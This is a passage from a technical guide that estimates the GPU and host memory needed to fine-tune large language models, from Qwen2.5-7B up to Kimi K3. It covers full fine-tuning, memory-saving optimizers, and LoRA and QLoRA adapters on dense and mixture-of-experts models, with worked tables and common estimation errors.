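| Qwen2.5-72B | 864 GB | 1,152 GB | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,440 GB | 1,920 GB | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 8.1 TB | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1T) | 12 TB | 16 TB | 200 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 33.6 TB | 44.8 TB | 560 |

The chip counts are slightly low because they leave little or no memory for anything else. Two eight-chip servers have 1,280 GB, so the 72B model would leave 128 GB for activations, or 8 GB per chip. Seventy such servers would hold K3's state with no memory left over.

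The counts also assume that the software splits the state between the chips. In basic data parallelism, each GPU trains on different text but keeps a full copy of the state, so adding GPUs doesn't reduce the memory each one needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed that a 7.5B model on 64 GPUs needs 120 GB per GPU with full copies. Splitting the optimizer state reduces this to 31.4 GB, splitting the gradients too reduces it to 16.6 GB, and splitting the weights as well reduces it to 1.9 GB. The last step increases the traffic between GPUs by half, which matters more for cards that communicate over PCIe.

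### Activations

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived the standard formula for activation memory by adding up everything the backward pass needs from one layer:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in each sequence, b is the number of sequences the GPU processes together, h is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), and a is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. The attention part contributes 11 of the 34, the feed-forward part 19, and the normalization steps 4. Multiplying by the number of layers, L, gives the total.

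The term 5as/h comes from the tables of attention scores, which have an entry for every pair of tokens. In the Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B, each head handles 128 numbers, so a/h is 1/128 and the term is 5s/128. At 4,096 tokens that is 160, almost five times the total for the layer's other activations. Modern training software mostly avoids this term with FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full tables. Activation memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

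The next table gives the results for one sequence of 4,096 tokens. The last column is for a program that uses FlashAttention, stores only the input to each layer, and recomputes one layer at a time.

| Model | Layers | Width | Everything stored | With FlashAttention | With full recomputation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 80 GB | 14 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5,120 | 195 GB | 34 GB | 2.7 GB |
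| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 260 GB | 46 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 8,192 | 521 GB | 91 GB | 6.5 GB |

These numbers are rough because the formula assumes an older layer design whose feed-forward part is four times as wide as the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward part is 5.3 times as wide as the model and has an extra matrix, so the middle column is probably too low by a third or more for that model. The feed-forward design doesn't affect the saved layer inputs, which make up most of the last column.

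Full recomputation stores only 2sbh bytes per layer and runs each layer's forward pass again during the backward pass. Since the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, a second forward pass should add about 33% to the time. Korthikanti and colleagues observed 30–40% more time on A100s. They also tried recomputing only the attention scores, which take a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For GPT-3 (175B parameters), this cut activation memory by 70% and added 2.7% to the arithmetic. On one layer of a 22B model, it added 7% to the time, compared with 39% for recomputing the whole layer.

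Reducing b also saves memory. With gradient accumulation, the program processes a few sequences at a time, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. The result is about the same as with a large batch, but only a few sequences' activations are in memory at once. Gradient accumulation doesn't reduce the memory needed for a single long document. Even with full recomputation, one sequence of 131,072 tokens needs 172 GB for the 72B model's saved layer inputs alone.

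### The output layer

At the end of the forward pass, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Storing the logits at 32 bits takes 4sbv bytes, where v is the vocabulary size. Korthikanti and colleagues called this amount negligible, which was reasonable for their vocabulary of 51,200 tokens and for runs that stored most of the activations.

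The memory for logits is now often too large to ignore, because vocabularies have grown and recomputation has shrunk the other activations. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000. For one 4,096-token sequence, its logits take 4 bytes × 4,096 × 152,000 = 2.5 GB, about three times as much as all the saved layer inputs, and their gradients can take another 2.5 GB.

*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this layer accounted for 65% of the memory in training Llama 3 8B, and 89% for Gemma 2 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. These shares are for training with very large batches on 16 GPUs that split the weights and optimizer state between them, so they would be lower on a single GPU with a small batch.

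This memory is easy to save because the loss depends only on the logit of the correct token and one sum over all the others. A program can compute the logits in small blocks, add each block to the sum and then discard it. Wijmans and colleagues used this method to cut the memory for Gemma 2's loss computation from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing down training. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) uses a similar method for Llama 3.1 8B and cuts the output layer's memory by more than 80%. An estimate should include logits unless the training software is known to compute them in blocks.

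### Storing the optimizer state in 8 bits

Adam's two averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so they are the obvious place to save memory. An 8-bit optimizer divides them into groups, stores the largest value in each group as a scaling factor, and stores each value as an 8-bit fraction of it. This reduces the averages to about 2 bytes and the total to about 10.

Rounding v causes trouble because Adam divides by its square root. If a value of v is a thousandth of the largest in its group, 255 evenly spaced steps round it to zero. Adam then divides by only the tiny constant ε and makes a huge update. Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, proved that the expected error from this kind of rounding grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and training diverged when they tried it.

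*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by storing √v instead of v. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.032, which rounds to step 8 of 255 instead of 0. The method also applies a different function to m and uses small groups of 32 values.

FlashOptim also reduces the memory used for weights. Storing both a 16-bit working weight and a 32-bit master weight duplicates much of the information. FlashOptim keeps the 16-bit weight but replaces the 32-bit one with an 8-bit correction, which records where the precise value lies within the range that rounds to the 16-bit weight. This takes 3 bytes instead of 6. With 2 bytes for gradients and 2 for the averages, the total is 7 bytes per parameter, plus about an eighth of a byte for scaling factors.

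They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy over three runs averaged 75.0% with FlashOptim and 75.1% with ordinary Adam, a difference well within the variation between runs. The optimizer step took 11.5 milliseconds with FlashOptim, compared with 12.5 for Adam. Peak memory fell by only 36%, from 175 to 113 GiB (a GiB is 7% more than a GB), because FlashOptim doesn't shrink activations.

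This is good evidence for fine-tuning an 8B model on one kind of task, but it doesn't prove that 8 bits are always enough. When Gupta and colleagues trained a 405M model from scratch with an older 8-bit version of Adam, its loss was higher than with ordinary Adam throughout training. They used groups of 2,048 values, so a single large value could reduce the precision of many more neighbours, which may explain some of the difference.

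A middle option is to store Adam's averages in 16 bits, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3. This saves 4 bytes per parameter and needs no special rounding scheme.

### Optimizers with one average

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, keeps only one average. *MuonQ* (2026) gives its rule for a weight matrix W with gradient G:

M = βM + G

W = W − η × polar(M)

The polar factor of a matrix keeps its directions but makes them all equally strong, so no single direction dominates the update. Muon doesn't store v, which reduces the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 12. It also doesn't divide by a stored average, so M can be stored with simple 8-bit rounding, which brings the total to about 9 bytes.

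The actual savings are a little smaller, because Muon updates only the matrices inside the layers, and Adam updates the rest, including the vocabulary tables. For a 2.7B model, Gupta and colleagues measured 20.7 GiB of optimizer state with Adam, 11.3 GiB with Muon and 4.3 GiB with 8-bit Muon. Storing Adam's part in 8 bits as well reduced the total to 2.8 GiB but slightly worsened the results.

They also fine-tuned a 1.4B model to follow instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers. The 8-bit version of Muon roughly tied with the 32-bit version, winning 50.8% of comparisons. Muon won 59.7% against Adam, but one model had been pre-trained with Muon and the other with Adam, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning with Muon.

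They paired the optimizers this way because earlier work had found that a model does best when it is fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pre-train it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the basis of K2.5, with Muon, so Muon is a natural choice for fine-tuning K2.5 and would cut the 16 TB to about 12 TB. DeepSeek trained V3 with Adam, so switching to Muon could lower the model's quality somewhat.

### Projecting the gradients

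GaLore (2024) keeps Adam but shrinks the matrices that Adam averages. It finds the r most important directions in a layer's gradient, projects the gradient onto them, and runs Adam on the resulting smaller matrix. It then expands the update to full size and applies it to all the weights. It picks new directions every few hundred steps, so over time training can change the weights in many more than r directions.

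For a square matrix of width n, the averages shrink from 8 bytes per parameter to 8r/n, and the stored directions take up to 4r/n more. If r is an eighth of n, together they take 1.5 bytes, and the total falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 9.5. Leaving out the master weights would reduce it to 5.5.

The GaLore paper tested fine-tuning mostly on RoBERTa, a model with about 125 million parameters, and came within half a point of full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks. That doesn't tell us much about a 72B model. GaLore 2 (2025) pre-trained a 7B model on up to 500 billion tokens, which is better evidence that the method works at scale, though not for fine-tuning. Finding the directions also takes time for large matrices, so GaLore 2 uses a faster approximation, and a related method called APOLLO uses random directions instead.

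### Updating one layer or block at a time

Ordinary training computes all the gradients before it updates any weights. LOMO updates each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discards the gradient. It also uses plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages of the gradients. Memory therefore holds only the 16-bit weights and one layer's gradients, which take slightly more than 2 bytes per parameter. LOMO's developers fine-tuned a 65B model on a machine with eight RTX 3090s, which entry 3A090 does not cover.

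Plain gradient descent usually trains language models less well than Adam. AdaLomo, a later version of LOMO, restores some of Adam's benefit by storing an average for each row and column of a matrix instead of for each weight, which takes very little memory.

The early updates also work with Adam. FlashOptim offers them as an option, which lowers its total from 7 bytes per parameter to 5. But they conflict with gradient accumulation, which has to keep the gradients until the whole batch is finished. A user with little memory may have to choose between saving those 2 bytes per parameter and training with a larger batch.

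BAdam trains one block of the model, such as a single layer, with ordinary Adam for perhaps a hundred steps, then freezes it and moves to the next. The whole model takes 2 bytes per parameter, and only the current block needs the other 14. For a 7B model with 28 layers, that is 14 GB for the weights and about 3.5 GB for the block. The BAdam paper reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on one RTX 3090 and getting better scores on a chat benchmark than with low-rank fine-tuning. Each layer gets only a small share of the training steps, so a task that requires large changes throughout the model may need a longer run.

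### Training without a backward pass

MeZO (2023) fine-tunes a model without computing gradients. It shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the loss, then shifts them the opposite way and measures it again. It then moves the weights along that direction toward the lower loss, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two losses. It regenerates the random direction from its seed instead of storing it. MeZO needs about as much memory as running the model, which is 2 bytes per parameter and almost nothing for activations.

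But MeZO needs many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning, because each step uses one random direction among billions, which is a very noisy substitute for a gradient. On a 13B model, it came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or did better, on 7 of 11 tasks, but it took 20,000 steps on training sets of only 1,000 examples. Most of the tasks were classification or short question answering. MeZO would probably be too slow for teaching a model something very new.

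QZO (2025) extends the idea to 4-bit models by changing only the scaling factors of the 4-bit codes. It can fine-tune a 13B model on a single 24 GB GPU, but this isn't full fine-tuning in the strict sense, because the codes themselves stay fixed.

### Comparing the methods

This table compares the methods for two of the example models, again without activations. Moving the optimizer state to host memory is another option, which reduces GPU memory use but not total memory use.

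| Method | Bytes per parameter | 7B | 72B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 16 | 112 GB | 1,152 GB | none |
| Adam without master weights | 12 | 84 GB | 864 GB | loses small updates |
| Muon | 12 | 84 GB | 864 GB | may not suit models trained with Adam |
| Adam with 8-bit averages | 10 | 70 GB | 720 GB | quality depends on the rounding scheme |
| GaLore, r = n/8 | about 9.5 | 67 GB | 684 GB | few fine-tuning tests on large models |
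| 8-bit Muon | about 9 | 63 GB | 648 GB | as for Muon |
| FlashOptim's Adam | 7 | 49 GB | 504 GB | fine-tuning test on one 8B model |
| The same with early updates | 5 | 35 GB | 360 GB | no gradient accumulation |
| BAdam | slightly over 2 | 18 GB | 157 GB | trains one block at a time |
| LOMO | slightly over 2 | 15 GB | 146 GB | weaker optimizer, no accumulation |
| MeZO | 2 | 14 GB | 144 GB | many more steps |

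For someone who wants the results of ordinary full fine-tuning, 7 bytes per parameter is probably the lowest figure that good recent evidence supports, or 5 if the whole batch fits in memory at once. The methods near 2 bytes change how the model learns. LOMO and MeZO also apply their updates directly to 16-bit weights, so small updates can be lost to rounding.

### Common errors in estimates

The largest error comes from using an MoE model's active parameters instead of its total parameters. For K3, this gives 1.7 TB instead of 44.8 TB.

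Another mistake is to multiply the download size by eight. K3's 4-bit weights take 1.4 TB, and ordinary full fine-tuning takes 32 times that.

The 62% saving that Gupta and colleagues report for 8-bit Muon is a share of Muon's optimizer state. Total storage per parameter falls from 12 bytes to 9, a saving of 25%. Adding the 4 bytes that Muon saves to the 6 that 8-bit averages save would overstate the combined saving, because both figures include the space for v.

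Confusing GB with GiB causes smaller errors. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues write that a 7B model needs 112 GiB, but 7 billion times 16 bytes is 112 GB, or 104 GiB. When the estimate is close to a card's capacity, this difference can change whether a job appears to fit.

An estimate of 16 bytes per parameter is too low for an actual run. That rule gives about 128 GB for Llama-3.1-8B, but Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured a peak of 188 GB with ordinary Adam, even with recomputation. Activations and temporary data probably account for most of the other 60 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that temporary buffers alone could take 4 bytes per parameter. They also found that in extreme cases a run failed with over 30% of the memory still free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

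## Computing the memory for low-rank and quantized fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, so only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer state. Quantized fine-tuning (QLoRA) also stores the frozen model in about 4 bits per parameter. For a 72B model, LoRA cuts total memory from over 1,150 GB to about 160 GB, and QLoRA to about 57 GB.

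### How an adapter works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With an adapter, it computes

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, A turns the same d_in numbers into r numbers, and B turns those r into d_out. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64, while d_in and d_out are in the thousands. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training changes B.

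Training changes only A and B, which together have r × (d_in + d_out) parameters, while W has d_in × d_out. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 16, A and B have 262,144 parameters, or 0.4% of the 67 million in W.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the user can add it to W after training and get a model with no extra parts. BA can change W in at most r independent directions, but Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning rarely needs more.

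### The count for a 72B model

One layer of Qwen2.5-72B has seven large matrices. The table gives the adapter's size for each at rank 16, using the model's published dimensions.

| Matrix | d_in | d_out | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
| Attention: key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 147,456 |
| Attention: value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 147,456 |
| Attention: output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 262,144 |
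| Feed-forward: gate | 8,192 | 29,568 | 604,160 |
| Feed-forward: up | 8,192 | 29,568 | 604,160 |
| Feed-forward: down | 29,568 | 8,192 | 604,160 |
| One layer | | | 2,631,680 |

The model has 80 layers, so the adapter has 210.5 million parameters, or 0.29% of the model. At 16 bytes each, they take 3.4 GB, including 2.9 GB for gradients and optimizer state. The frozen weights take 144 GB at 16 bits. The total before activations is about 147 GB, compared with 1,152 GB for full fine-tuning. The adapter's memory grows in proportion to its rank, so a rank-64 adapter would take 13.5 GB.

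Hu and colleagues reported a similar result for GPT-3 (175B), where low-rank fine-tuning cut GPU memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the 16-bit weights alone. This saving is threefold, rather than the eightfold that the 16-byte estimate implies, because their starting figure of 1.2 TB is only about 7 bytes per parameter.

They put adapters only on the attention matrices. Later work mostly favours adapters on all the linear layers, so the count above includes the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Llama-3.1-8B, and the one on the feed-forward matrices (0.24B parameters) learned better than the one on the attention matrices (0.25B). At rank 256, the same article gives 0.49B parameters for feed-forward, 0.25B for attention and 0.70B for both. These figures are consistent only if each includes about 0.03B for an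 adapter on the output layer. The count for the 72B model omits the output layer, which would add only 2.6 million parameters.

### Why activations stay large

Let δ be the error signal that reaches a layer's output during the backward pass. The computer then needs three results:

gradient of B = (α/r) δ(Ax)ᵀ

gradient of A = (α/r) Bᵀδxᵀ

error signal for the layer below = Wᵀδ + (α/r) AᵀBᵀδ

The gradient of A contains x, the layer's full-size input, so the program has to save or recompute x, just as in full fine-tuning. The backward pass also needs the frozen weights, because the error signal contains W. The only calculation the program can skip is the gradient of W.

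When only a few matrices have adapters, the program can discard some of the inputs to the matrices. This helps little if the program recomputes activations, because it then stores little except the input to each layer, which takes the same space with or without LoRA. One 4,096-token sequence still needs about 6.5 GB on the 72B model, plus up to 5 GB for the logits and their gradients.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, an older Meta model, on one sequence of 512 tokens takes 26 MB for the adapter, 567 MB for the activations and 5,048 MB for the 4-bit weights. The paper concludes that a smaller adapter saves hardly any memory, so a user may as well put adapters throughout the model. Its figure of 18 MB for activations with recomputation seems too low. That figure equals 567 MB divided by the model's 32 layers, so it probably covers only the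 layer being recomputed and omits the saved layer inputs, which would add 134 MB.

### Storing the frozen model in 4 bits

The frozen weights never change, so they don't need the precision that tiny updates require. QLoRA therefore stores them in 4 bits, in four steps.

1. The program divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and finds the largest absolute value in each block. This is the block's scale factor.
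2. It divides every weight by the scale factor, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and stores the nearest of sixteen fixed values as a 4-bit code.
3. Whenever a layer runs, the program looks up the values, multiplies them by the scale factor, and gets a temporary 16-bit copy of the matrix. It does the multiplication in 16 bits and then discards the copy.
4. In the backward pass it makes the copy again to compute the error signal. It computes gradients for A and B only, and the codes stay as they are.

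The sixteen values form a format called NF4. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so NF4 has more values near zero, where most weights are. Its positive values start at 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25 and end at 0.72 and 1. If the largest weight in a block is 0.10, dividing a weight of 0.03 by it gives 0.3. The nearest NF4 value is 0.338, so the program recovers the weight as 0.0338.

A 32-bit scale factor for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues stored the scale factors in 8 bits, with one 32-bit factor for each group of 256. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. Other 4-bit formats store scale factors differently.

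| Format | Weights per scale factor | Bits per weight, with scale factors | GB per trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 with 8-bit scale factors | 64 | 4.127 | 516 |
| MXFP4 (Kimi K3, gpt-oss-120b) | 32 | 4.25 | 531 |
| NVFP4 (NVIDIA's format) | 16 | 4.5 | 563 |
| INT4 as in Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 4.5 | 563 |
| NF4 with 32-bit scale factors | 64 | 4.5 | 563 |

Programs usually leave the vocabulary tables at 16 bits, which increases memory proportionally more for small models. Qwen2.5-72B takes 36 GB for the 4-bit codes alone, 37 GB with scale factors, and 41 GB with 16-bit vocabulary tables as well. Qwen2.5-7B takes 3.5 GB for the codes alone and about 5.5 GB with both additions.

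In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune a 65B model on a single 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. They estimated that full fine-tuning would have taken over 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Their rank-64 adapter had about 800 million parameters, so Adam's two averages alone would take 6.4 GB at 32 bits. To handle brief peaks in memory use, they used a paged optimizer, which moves the optimizer state to host memory when the GPU runs out of space and brings it back for the update. Without paging, a 33B model didn't quite fit on a 24 GB card, even with sequences of only 512 tokens.

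The method has changed little since then. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes the same 4-bit format, compressed scale factors and paged optimizer.

### Where adapters go in a mixture-of-experts model

The adapter is small in a dense model, but in an MoE model, covering the routed experts at the same rank can make it about a hundred times bigger, because each expert's matrices need their own A and B. Experts are also narrow, so an adapter of a given rank is larger relative to the matrix it modifies. At rank 16, it adds 0.25% to the parameters of a feed-forward matrix in Qwen2.5-72B and 1% to those of an expert matrix in Kimi K2.5.

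The table compares three choices, counting 16 bytes of memory per adapter parameter. The K3 figures outside the routed experts are rough because they assume an attention head size of 128.

| Model | Rank 16 on attention and shared experts only | Routed experts too, at a reduced rank | Routed experts too, at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12M parameters, 0.2 GB | 0.33B, 5 GB (rank 4) | 1.3B, 21 GB |
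| DeepSeek-V3 | 126M, 2 GB | 0.95B, 15 GB (rank 2) | 6.7B, 107 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89M, 1.4 GB | 1.4B, 22 GB (rank 2) | 10.3B, 164 GB |
| Kimi K3 | about 0.25B, 4 GB | 1.9B, 30 GB (rank 1) | 26.6B, 425 GB |

The reduced rank follows Thinking Machines, which divided the rank by the number of experts active for each token. Rank 16 therefore becomes rank 2 for K2.5, which activates 8 routed experts, and rank 1 for K3, which activates 16.

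There is some evidence that a rank of 1 works. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained three MoE models of 20B to 30B parameters on a mathematics task and on a task that sorts requests by intent. Rank-1 adapters on the experts' own matrices averaged 68.5%, and rank 2 doubled the adapter parameters but raised the average by only 0.6 points. In a separate comparison of adapters of similar size, those on experts scored 68.6% and those on attention scored 61.7%. These models are much smaller than K3 and were tested on only two tasks, but the results suggest that the column with reduced ranks is a reasonable default.

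There are cheaper ways to cover the experts:

- A single adapter can bypass the whole expert block, taking the block's input and adding to its output. Li and colleagues got 68.4% this way at rank 256, but the models lost more of their general ability. On K2.5 it would take about 3.5 GB.
- *HELLoRA* (2026) puts adapters on only the experts that a task uses most. It finds them with a short trial run on 10% of the training data. If a quarter of K2.5's experts got rank-2 adapters, the adapter state would fall from 22 GB to about 6.5 GB.

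Giving every expert its own adapter takes more parameters than adapting a dense model. *ACE* (2026) points out that, for a fixed parameter budget, the rank available to each expert is inversely proportional to the number of experts. A rank-16 adapter on the feed-forward part of K2.5's one dense layer has 1.2 million parameters. Spreading the same number over 384 experts would give each a rank of about 0.1, below the minimum of 1.

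Fireworks, a company that rents out model training, says in *Make Kimi K3 Yours* that an adapter is "only megabytes". That is true of an adapter on K3's attention and shared experts, which takes about 500 MB at rank 16 after training, when only its 16-bit weights are kept. An adapter on all the routed experts takes 3.3 GB even at rank 1.

All the experts must be in memory, regardless of which ones have adapters. For K2.5 at 4 bits, choosing between the first two columns changes the total by only about 3%. Rank-16 adapters on every expert would increase the total by more than a quarter.

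### Models released in 4 or 8 bits

Dettmers and colleagues started from 16-bit models and rounded them to 4 bits. K2.5 and K3 are released with 4-bit experts and were trained to account for the rounding. Training an adapter on the weights as released therefore adds no further rounding error to the frozen model.

However, only the routed experts are in 4 bits. In K3 these make up 247,296 of the 249,694 weight tensors, according to an inventory in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*. The download is bigger than the 1.4 TB that 4 bits per parameter would give, because the attention layers and shared experts aren't quantized to 4 bits. The 2.72T expert parameters take 1,445 GB in MXFP4, and the other 55B or so take 110 GB at 16 bits. The sum matches the 1.55 TB that hudabey gives for the original files in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*.

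The saving depends on software that can train with the released format. LMSYS (2026) trained an adapter directly on K3's 4-bit files with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The company Applied Compute uses 16-bit weights in its training system for K3, and these take up about 5.6 TB of GPU memory. K2 Thinking is an earlier model with the same 4-bit experts as K2.5. Moonshot refers users who want 16-bit weights for it to a separate unpacking tool, as quoted in the forum thread *Python script to decompress tensors?*. The conversion needs disk space for about 600 GB of packed files and 2 TB of unpacked ones.

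An adapter trained on 4-bit weights is also harder to merge into the model. Its changes to the weights are often smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits would erase many of those changes. The simplest solution is to keep the adapter separate and add its output whenever the model runs.

DeepSeek-V3's weights are released in 8-bit precision and take up about 671 GB. A user can also expand them to 16 bits, which doubles the size to 1,342 GB, or round all the large matrices to 4 bits, which reduces it to about 349 GB. If the attention layers and shared experts stay at 16 bits, the 4-bit version is closer to 370 GB.

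### Totals for the example models

The adapter in this table has rank 16, with the reduced rank on routed experts. The activation allowance is rounded up and covers one 4,096-token sequence with FlashAttention and full recomputation, plus 32-bit logits and their gradients. The 16-bit weight figures use rounded parameter counts. The 4-bit figures include scale factors and any weights that stay at 16 bits.

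| Model | Weights, 16-bit | Weights, 4-bit | Adapter state | Activation allowance | Total, 16-bit | Total, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 GB | 5.5 GB | 0.6 GB | 7 GB | 22 GB | 13 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 GB | 10 GB | 1.1 GB | 8 GB | 37 GB | 19 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GB | 19 GB | 2.1 GB | 9 GB | 75 GB | 30 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 GB | 41 GB | 3.4 GB | 12 GB | 159 GB | 57 GB |
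| gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 65 GB | 5 GB | 9 GB | 254 GB | 79 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,342 GB | 349 GB | 15 GB | 11 GB | 1,368 GB | 375 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,000 GB | 594 GB | 22 GB | 12 GB | 2,034 GB | 628 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,560 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | 5,645 GB | 1,605 GB |

The totals leave out temporary 16-bit copies, buffers and wasted space. They also don't distinguish accelerator memory from host memory, which can hold much of the total.

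Activations make up a large share of the total for the small models, so there is room to reduce their memory use. Computing the logits in blocks would cut almost 5 GB from each Qwen total. With sequences of 512 tokens, the activation allowance for the 72B model falls to about 1.5 GB and the total to 46 GB, so the model can just fit on a 48 GB card.

The 16-bit totals agree fairly well with a published measurement. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes low-rank fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits with about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2–1.3 TB of host memory, a total of about 1,270 to 1,370 GB, nearly all of it for frozen weights. The run used rank 8 and 512-token sequences, so its total should be slightly lower than those in the table.

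### A 1T model, line by line

Kimi K2.5 has the same layer dimensions as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2*, lists 61 layers (one of them dense), a width of 7,168, and 384 routed experts of width 2,048.

1. **Routed experts.** Each has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the total is 1,015B.
2. **Everything else.** Attention has 6.2B parameters, the shared experts 2.6B, the vocabulary tables 2.3B and the dense layer's feed-forward part 0.4B. The total is about 11.6B.
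3. **Frozen weights.** The routed experts take 1,015B × 4.5 / 8 = 571 GB. The rest take 11.6B × 2 = 23 GB. The total is 594 GB.
4. **Adapter outside the routed experts.** At rank 16 it has 61 million parameters on attention, 27 million on the shared experts and 1 million on the dense layer, or 89 million in total.
5. **Adapter on the routed experts.** At rank 2 it has 2 × (7,168 + 2,048) × 3 × 384 × 60 = 1.27B parameters.
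6. **Adapter state.** The two parts have 1.36B parameters, which take 22 GB at 16 bytes each.
7. **Activations.** The saved layer inputs take 2 × 4,096 × 7,168 × 61 = 3.6 GB. Recomputing one layer takes about 2 GB, and the logits and their gradients take 5.4 GB. That makes 11 GB, or 12 GB with a small margin.
8. **Temporary 16-bit copies.** These take 0.09 GB if the program converts one expert at a time, or 34 GB if it converts a whole layer.

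The total is between 628 and 662 GB, compared with about 16 TB for ordinary full fine-tuning. Line 3 matches the 594 GB download size that *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gives for K2 Thinking.

### Common errors in estimates

Counting only active parameters understates the memory needed, and the mistake is even more tempting here than in full fine-tuning because the results look so manageable. K2.5's 32B active parameters would take 18 GB at 4.5 bits, which would fit on a gaming card, but the real figure is 33 times as high.

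The temporary 16-bit copies are easy to forget because they take little memory in dense models. Expanding a whole layer of Qwen2.5-72B takes 1.8 GB. Expanding the routed experts in one layer takes 6 GB in gpt-oss-120b, 23 GB in DeepSeek-V3, 34 GB in K2.5 and 59 GB in K3. Fine-tuning can therefore run out of memory at the first layer even when the 4-bit weights fit comfortably. Good software avoids this by converting the weights in small pieces during the multiplication.

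Some programs also keep permanent extra copies of the weights. KVCache-AI write that their software stores a transposed copy of the expert weights to speed up the backward pass. For DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits, a full second copy would take another 1.3 TB. They report enough host memory for only one copy, so it isn't clear how the software stores both.

Users sometimes train the vocabulary tables in full when they add new tokens, for example for another language. This can take more memory than the whole adapter. In Qwen2.5-72B, the two tables together have 2.5B parameters, which would take 40 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 3.4 GB for the adapter.

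Several cards can share the frozen model only if the software splits it between them, which it may not do by default. Without that split, two 24 GB cards cannot fine-tune the 32B model in the table (30 GB at 4 bits).

Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the size of K2's 8-bit release as 958.52 GB, but about 1.03T parameters at one byte each take at least roughly 1,030 GB. His figure is almost certainly in GiB, which would make it 1,029 GB.

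## Deciding whether low-rank fine-tuning serves the purpose

The memory that LoRA and QLoRA save matters only if the resulting model can do its job. LoRA usually performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning on small datasets, and often does in reinforcement learning too. It performs much worse when trained on billions of tokens of new text. Researchers disagree about some of the cases in between, partly because some tuned their runs more carefully than others.

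### Small datasets

The best-known argument for LoRA is an article by Thinking Machines, a company that sells LoRA training. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, for one pass over an instruction-following dataset and part of a reasoning dataset. It tried several learning rates for every setting and compared the loss.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Low-rank runs started on the same curve but fell behind at a step that depended on the rank. Attention-only adapters also underperformed in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and in runs with little data.

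LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both can give a poor LoRA result that is not caused by its low rank. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent replication on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples, found roughly the same ratio, and its LoRA runs matched full fine-tuning.

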